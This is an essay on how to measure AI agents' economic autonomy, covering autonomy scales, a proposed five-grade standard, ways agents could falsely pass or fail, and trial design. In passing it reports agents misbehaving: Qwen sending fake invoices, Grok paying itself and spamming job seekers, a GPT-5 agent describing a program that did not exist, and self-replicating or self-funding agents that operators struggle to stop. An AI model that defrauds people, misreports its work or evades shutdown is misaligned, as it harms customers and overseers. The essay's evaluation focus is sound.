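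In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) see a strength in the test's focus on a long, complex task that people value. The test also needs no panel of judges, because customers decide whether the products are worth buying. Morris and colleagues object that the test is narrow and that rewarding only profit could encourage harmful conduct.

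Hackaday (2023) complained that most people would fail the test, and that a spreadsheet script that picks mutual funds could pass it, given enough time. The deadline rules out the script, since money growing at 10% a year takes about 24 years to increase tenfold. But it also makes the test harder for everyone else. An agent that turned $100,000 into $130,000 in a few months would fail, even though that is a better return than many shopkeepers get.

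The instruction is also ambiguous about profit. An agent that bought $100,000 of goods, sold them at cost and did this ten times would have $1 million in sales and no profit.

An agent could pass the test by luck, even if the $1 million has to be in the bank at the end. A gambler who places $100,000 on one fair bet that pays nine to one has a 10% chance of ending with $1 million. If seven agents each made a separate bet like that, the chance that at least one passed would be 52%. Limiting the agent to retail rules out casinos and trading accounts, but an agent that spends its whole budget on stock of one fashionable toy before Christmas is making a similar bet.

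An agent might also get rich through hype. Truth Terminal, the chatbot with a joke religion, became a millionaire on paper without selling anything. Hidden human help is harder to rule out, because Suleyman's rules allow people to approve steps. Suppose an agent proposes ten products, nine of which would lose money, and the person in charge approves only the tenth. The accounts would show that the product was a good choice, but not who chose it.

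Crime may be the easiest way for an agent to pass a test of economic autonomy. Bottleneck Labs caught Qwen sending fake invoices. If strangers had paid a quarter of the total billed, Qwen would have turned its $300 into more than $3,000 within 72 hours.

### Published scales of autonomy

Engineers rated machines by how independently they could operate long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of a company's own agents, traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote control of undersea equipment. The car industry's levels of driving automation are a later example.

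Three newer scales deal with AI. Morris and colleagues grade the AI's role in six levels, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists in its summary of their paper. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the role left to the user, and the TrustX framework adopts this scale. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grades agents by what keeps them running.

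| Level | Role of the AI (Morris) | Role of the user (Feng) | What keeps the agent running (Qu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | – |
| 1 | Tool | Operator, who directs every action | A sponsor's money |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator, who shares the work | Its own income |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant, who gives advice | Copies that multiply faster than people shut them down |
| 4 | Expert | Approver, who resolves blockages | The same, plus the ability to change its own methods |
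| 5 | Agent | Observer, who can only switch it off | – |

Levels on different scales can't be compared directly. "Consultant" refers to the AI on one scale and the human on another, so a company that advertises a "level 3" agent has said very little unless it names the scale.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something a developer chooses, separately from how capable the agent is. A poor agent that nobody can interrupt therefore has more autonomy than a brilliant one that must ask before each step. In the September trial, the seven agents worked with almost no human involvement until Bottleneck Labs switched two of them off. That places them at or near the top of Feng's scale, although none had a genuine sale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such definitions, repeats a claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be right if "fully autonomous" includes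 being good at the job, but it is doubtful if the phrase only means that nobody steps in.

A scale of supervision can't measure economic autonomy by itself, and it can exaggerate small differences. Company safety frameworks, including a 2024 version of Anthropic's, have treated an agent's ability to generate its own revenue as a sign of higher risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to earn money is about as risky as one that needs none.

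Qu and colleagues come closest to an economic test. Their second level begins when an agent's expected revenue over some period at least equals what it spends on models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The formula leaves out the cost of goods and of any human help, so an agent could reach this level and still lose money once those costs are counted. They also note a lack of comprehensive tests that measure both revenue and running costs.

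### Five grades and what would establish them

The trials suggest a scale that grades what an agent achieves in business and treats supervision as a cost.

| Grade | Observation that would establish it |
|---|---|
| 1. Completes paid work | Unconnected clients pay for and keep the results of most jobs the agent accepts, and nobody repairs the work first |
| 2. Runs a given business at full-cost profit | Audited accounts show a full-cost profit over a year in a business that people chose |
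| 3. Finds and starts a profitable business | Given seed capital and an open-ended goal, the agent reaches full-cost profit in a share of runs that the researchers set beforehand |
| 4. Funds itself over time | For a year, customers' payments cover every bill, nobody adds money, and the bills total at least ten times the seed capital |
| 5. Adapts when its source of income closes | Researchers cut off its main income without warning, and it covers its bills again by a set date without advice |

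Grade 1 counts only the jobs an agent accepts, because knowing which work to turn down is part of the skill. An agent that accepted 41 of 100 jobs and did nearly all of them well would pass, but it would fail if it had accepted all 100 and done only those 41 well. The agent doesn't need to make a profit at this grade, but its clients have to be real, so fees credited by a benchmark don't count.

The one-year period matters at grade 2 because most shops have good and bad seasons. The Stockholm café's accounts would have looked quite different if they had covered only the first two weeks.

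Grade 4 includes its odd condition because seed capital can look like income. An agent with $10,000 and bills of $20 a day can run for 500 days without a customer. If it had to pay $100,000 in bills, it would need income.

At grade 5, researchers might suspend the agent's advertising account or stop it from selling its main product. They should leave some of its businesses alone for comparison, since sales can fall and recover for other reasons. Qu and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which an agent notices a problem, proposes a change, tests it, puts it into use and undoes it if it fails. They also warn that agents' attempts to improve themselves can break things that worked. An agent that replaced its lost advertising but stopped answering customers would not have adapted.

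An agent doesn't have to reach the grades in order. A trading bot might reach grade 4 by funding itself for years in a market that people picked for it, without ever having found a business. An agent could also find a profitable business and lose everything when Google changed its rules.

A test of economic autonomy should require real sales, because persuading strangers to buy is a large part of earning money and the part where agents have done worst. Morris and colleagues would object to this requirement. They argue that a test of general ability should measure what a system could do, because using it in the world adds legal and social obstacles unrelated to skill. This is reasonable for general intelligence, but without real buyers, a test of economic autonomy would miss most of what it needs to measure.

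### How an agent could seem to pass

False positives caused by publicity are the hardest to remove afterward. PYMNTS reported on the café within a month of its opening, and such articles are free advertising that an ordinary café doesn't get. A test business should trade under an unknown name, and its researchers should not talk to reporters until the accounts close. The agent can still answer honestly if a customer asks whether it is an AI.

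Friendly customers have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) quotes Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs on the shop in Anthropic's office: "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He may be right about that shop, but its customers worked for the company that made the model, had few other places to buy a tungsten cube, and could walk over from their desks. Andon Labs also found that people at most of its office locations tried to trick the agents several times a day. An office is therefore easier than other markets in some ways and harder in others, so a profit there is good evidence only about offices.

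Leaving out token costs can make an agent that loses money look profitable. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a figure from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, of roughly $1 an hour to run its M2.5 model. At that rate, a week of nonstop work would cost about $168. The remaining $32 or so would pay for less than two hours of human help at $20 an hour.

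Human labor is easier to miss than tokens because it often looks like conversation. When the vending agent with the one-dollar Cybertruck finally asked for help, it mentioned that a customer it called a trusted advisor had warned it about its finances. A timesheet would not record that customer's advice. Agents' own accounts of who did what can't replace such records, because they can be false. Another vending agent, running on GPT-5, described in detail a program that filled its Amazon shopping carts and stopped for a person to click "buy," but Andon Labs says the program did not exist.

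Withholding human help is one way to find out where an agent depends on it. Staff at Andon Labs handled refunds by hand, and when they once failed to respond for a while, the agent in charge filled its notes with messages about a "nuclear payment" crisis. The lapse revealed that the agent had been relying on them for this work.

Success stories can mislead even when they are all true. If 500 people each start a business with an agent and 2% of the businesses make a profit by luck, there will be about ten true success stories, and most of the other 490 owners won't post about their results. Readers can't count the failures from posts, so the count has to come from whoever sold the software or ran the trial.

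Payments an agent makes to itself, like Grok's $5 in September, are easy to detect if someone checks. An auditor should trace each payment to the buyer and exclude from the agent's earnings any money that came from the agent, its operator or anyone either of them had paid.

### How a capable agent could fail

A run can be too short for a good business to show a profit. Suppose an agent spends $800 on setting up and then clears $10 a day. It is $768 down after 77 hours but breaks even after 80 days. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* argues that real work requires agents to run for days or weeks, but the group stopped its agent after a day, explaining that it wasn't impressed enough to let it continue. That was sensible with its own money, but stopping whenever the early results look bad also ends any businesses that would have become profitable later.

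Strict rules can also hide ability. Faisal reports that in the Make Me a Million test, GPT-6.2 Astra turned away a Santa actor who was available within the 24 hours the rules allowed. It is hard to say whether this counts against the agent. A good manager would have understood the rule, but without it the agent might have taken the booking.

A test run with a poor harness mostly measures the harness. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol lost hours to a frozen browser and a virtual card whose security code it couldn't retrieve. Researchers can check for this problem by giving the same tools to a competent person who works only through the harness. If the agent fails to buy an ad and that person can't buy one either, the agent's failure isn't evidence about the model.

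Finally, most people may also fail in the market where the agent is tested. Selling Christmas gifts from a three-day-old website, for example, is hard for anyone. Without human businesses for comparison, nobody can tell whether an agent failed because it was weak or because the task was hopeless.

### What fifteen failures can show

The Make Me a Million test is the largest of the real trials, and none of its fifteen businesses made a profit. Let *p* be the chance that one business does so. If the businesses are independent, the chance that all fifteen fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

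*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18.

Fifteen independent failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 18%, at 95% confidence. It would take 59 in a row to bring that limit below 5%. If agents made a profit in one business out of ten, a test of 15 businesses would produce no profitable ones about 21% of the time. For an investor with many small businesses, one success in ten could be excellent if the winners earned enough.

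The businesses weren't independent, though, because each model ran five of them. Copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes. The results on Andon Labs' page show signs of this. Four of Claude Fable 5.2's businesses sold something, compared with one of Gemini 4 Neon's and none of Astra's. If the choice of model made no difference, some model would have at least four of the five businesses with sales only about 5% of the time.

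How much this matters depends on the claim. A claim about Fable can be based on five tries, while a claim about leading models in general has a sample of three models.

| What counts as one try | Tries without a profit | Highest success rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each business | 15 | 18% |
| Each business, for one model alone | 5 | 45% |
| Each model | 3 | 63% |

The last row is too pessimistic, since five businesses provide more evidence about a model than one does. The right figure for models in general is probably between 18% and 63%. But even the figures for a single model assume that its five businesses failed independently, and all fifteen used the same harness and rules in the same week of the year. If one of those conditions had made profit impossible, the whole test would count as a single trial.

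These limits apply only to making a profit within 77 hours, not counting computing costs. The chance of a profit after a year could be higher, because the business has more time to recover its setup costs, or lower, because it has to pay for its tokens.

### A convincing trial

In a better trial, the researchers would publish a plan before any agent begins. The plan would specify the models and the harness, the number of businesses, the closing date, the costs to subtract, the success rate that counts as a pass, and what happens if a computer breaks down. Fixing the closing date in advance would prevent the researchers from ending the trial when results happen to be good.

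A reasonable trial would have forty businesses, ten for each of four models. If a model had no successes in ten attempts, the upper limit on its success rate would be about 26%. The businesses should start at different times of year and be spread over several cities and at least two harnesses, so that one bad season, city or harness can't make them all fail. Running each business for a year at the September trial's rate of computing would cost nearly $50,000, or about $2 million for all forty. A small group like Bottleneck Labs couldn't afford this. An AI company could, but it would then need outsiders to run the trial.

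An independent accountant should have direct access to the bank, the payment processor and the token bills. Customers can often dispute a card payment for several months, so the final accounts should wait until most disputes are over. The accountant should also pick sales at random and contact the customers. If one sale in twenty is fake, a random sample of 59 will include at least one fake 95% of the time.

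The harness should automatically record every human intervention, including who intervened, how long it took and whether the agent asked for it. It should record rejections as carefully as approvals, because a person who blocks nine bad purchases has contributed more than one who types in a date of birth. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation," in which an agent first works alone and then tries again with increasing help until it succeeds. Repeating a year-long business up to five times would be impractical, but researchers could run groups of agents side by side, with people supplying only identities and signatures in one group and also approving purchases in another. The difference in profit between the groups would show how much the approvals were worth.

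A lawyer should review the agents' emails, advertisements and invoices each week and stop any business that deceives people or breaks the law. A stopped business should count as a failure in the results, since dropping it would raise the success rate of whichever model cheated most. Suleyman thought there should be a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone released such a system. The job seekers whom Grok spammed in September never agreed to take part in an experiment, which is a good reason to start with a few businesses and strict limits on messages.

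Human founders should run the same number of businesses, with the same capital, rules and dates. They should also be able to use the same AI models for help. Otherwise, better results for the agents might only mean that software builds websites quickly. With forty businesses in each group, the comparison would still be fairly imprecise. If about 30% succeeded in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points.

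Full-cost profit treats human founders and agents differently. A founder who works 500 hours at $20 an hour adds $10,000 of costs, so an agent could earn more profit while selling far less. That result is fair for an owner choosing whom to put in charge, but it is less useful as a measure of business skill, so the researchers should also report sales and costs separately.

The other comparison is with doing nothing. In an account paying 4%, $1,000 grows to $1,040 in a year, so a business that made a $30 profit on the same capital would have done poorly. The researchers should also publish the share of businesses that made a profit alongside the average. If 39 businesses lose $1,000 each and one makes $100,000, the average is a gain of $1,525, but the one success may have come from a lucky product. Giving a fresh copy of the agent the same capital and a different market would help to show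 whether it could repeat that success.

### The cases against the standard

The table gives the highest grade that each case could have established, and the main reason it did or did not.

| Case | Grade tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, November 2026 | 1 | Likely ability: the best model did 41% of past jobs well enough, but nobody paid |
| XBOW's security reports | 1 | Partly met: companies confirmed hundreds of flaws, with people reviewing the reports |
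| GPT-5.6 Sol's iPhone app | 2 | Not met: no revenue in a day |
| Anthropic's office shop, phase two | 2 | Unproven: goods sold above cost, but the published results omit tokens and labor |
| San Francisco shop and Stockholm café | 2 | Not met so far: losses after months of trading |
| Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench | 2, in simulation | Some simulated profits, with no real customers |
| Language models in Alpha Arena | 2 | Not met: most accounts lost money, and the runs were too short to rule out luck |
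| Conventional market-making bots | 2 | Met at leading firms, but people keep the strategies up to date |
| Seven agents, September 2026 | 3 | Not met: no genuine sales |
| Make Me a Million | 3 | Not met: fifteen losses before computing costs |
| Truth Terminal | 3 | Not met: gifts and a popular token, with a person managing the wallet |
| Automaton | 4 | Unproven: no public record of who paid the agents |

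The Make Me a Million test was aimed at grade 3, but Fable's 11 sales to strangers are also some evidence for grade 1. That evidence would be stronger with a record of refunds and of any work people did to complete the orders.

No case in the table tested grade 5. An agent needs a steady income before researchers can take it away.

### Does autonomy require goals of one's own?

One could object that none of these grades measures autonomy. The word originally meant living under one's own laws, and an agent that makes money because its operator told it to is following someone else's. On this view, an agent that passed all five grades would be an excellent tool, like a self-driving car whose passenger chooses the destination.

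Some people who take independent agents seriously support this objection. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents whose developers set the main goal, such as survival or steady revenue, and assume that the agents can't rewrite it. Even their "fully self-sovereign" agent is therefore carrying out a developer's instruction, possibly long after the developer has lost interest.

People can have a good deal of economic autonomy while working toward goals set by others. A manager hired to make a profit didn't choose that aim, but we still judge her by whether she can find customers and pay the bills. The effects on other people don't depend on where the goal came from either. A rival shop loses the same sales, and an operator has just as much trouble stopping a self-funding agent by cutting off its money. It also isn't clear what would count as a goal of one's own, since people get many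 of theirs from biology and upbringing.

Some evidence suggests that agents will trade without being told to. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes test environments in which agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without explicit economic instructions, they produced things of value, exchanged resources, temporarily supported one another and bargained over opportunities. This is weak evidence of independent goals, because the researchers created the scarcity that made trade useful, and language models learn from much text about people trading.

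The origin of a goal matters for predicting what an agent will do when its instructions change. An operator could test this by replacing the instruction "make money" with "close the business." If the agent read the new instruction and kept trading, that would be some evidence of an aim its operator hadn't given it. The operator would need to check the harness logs to confirm that the instruction arrived, since an agent that never received it would also keep trading.
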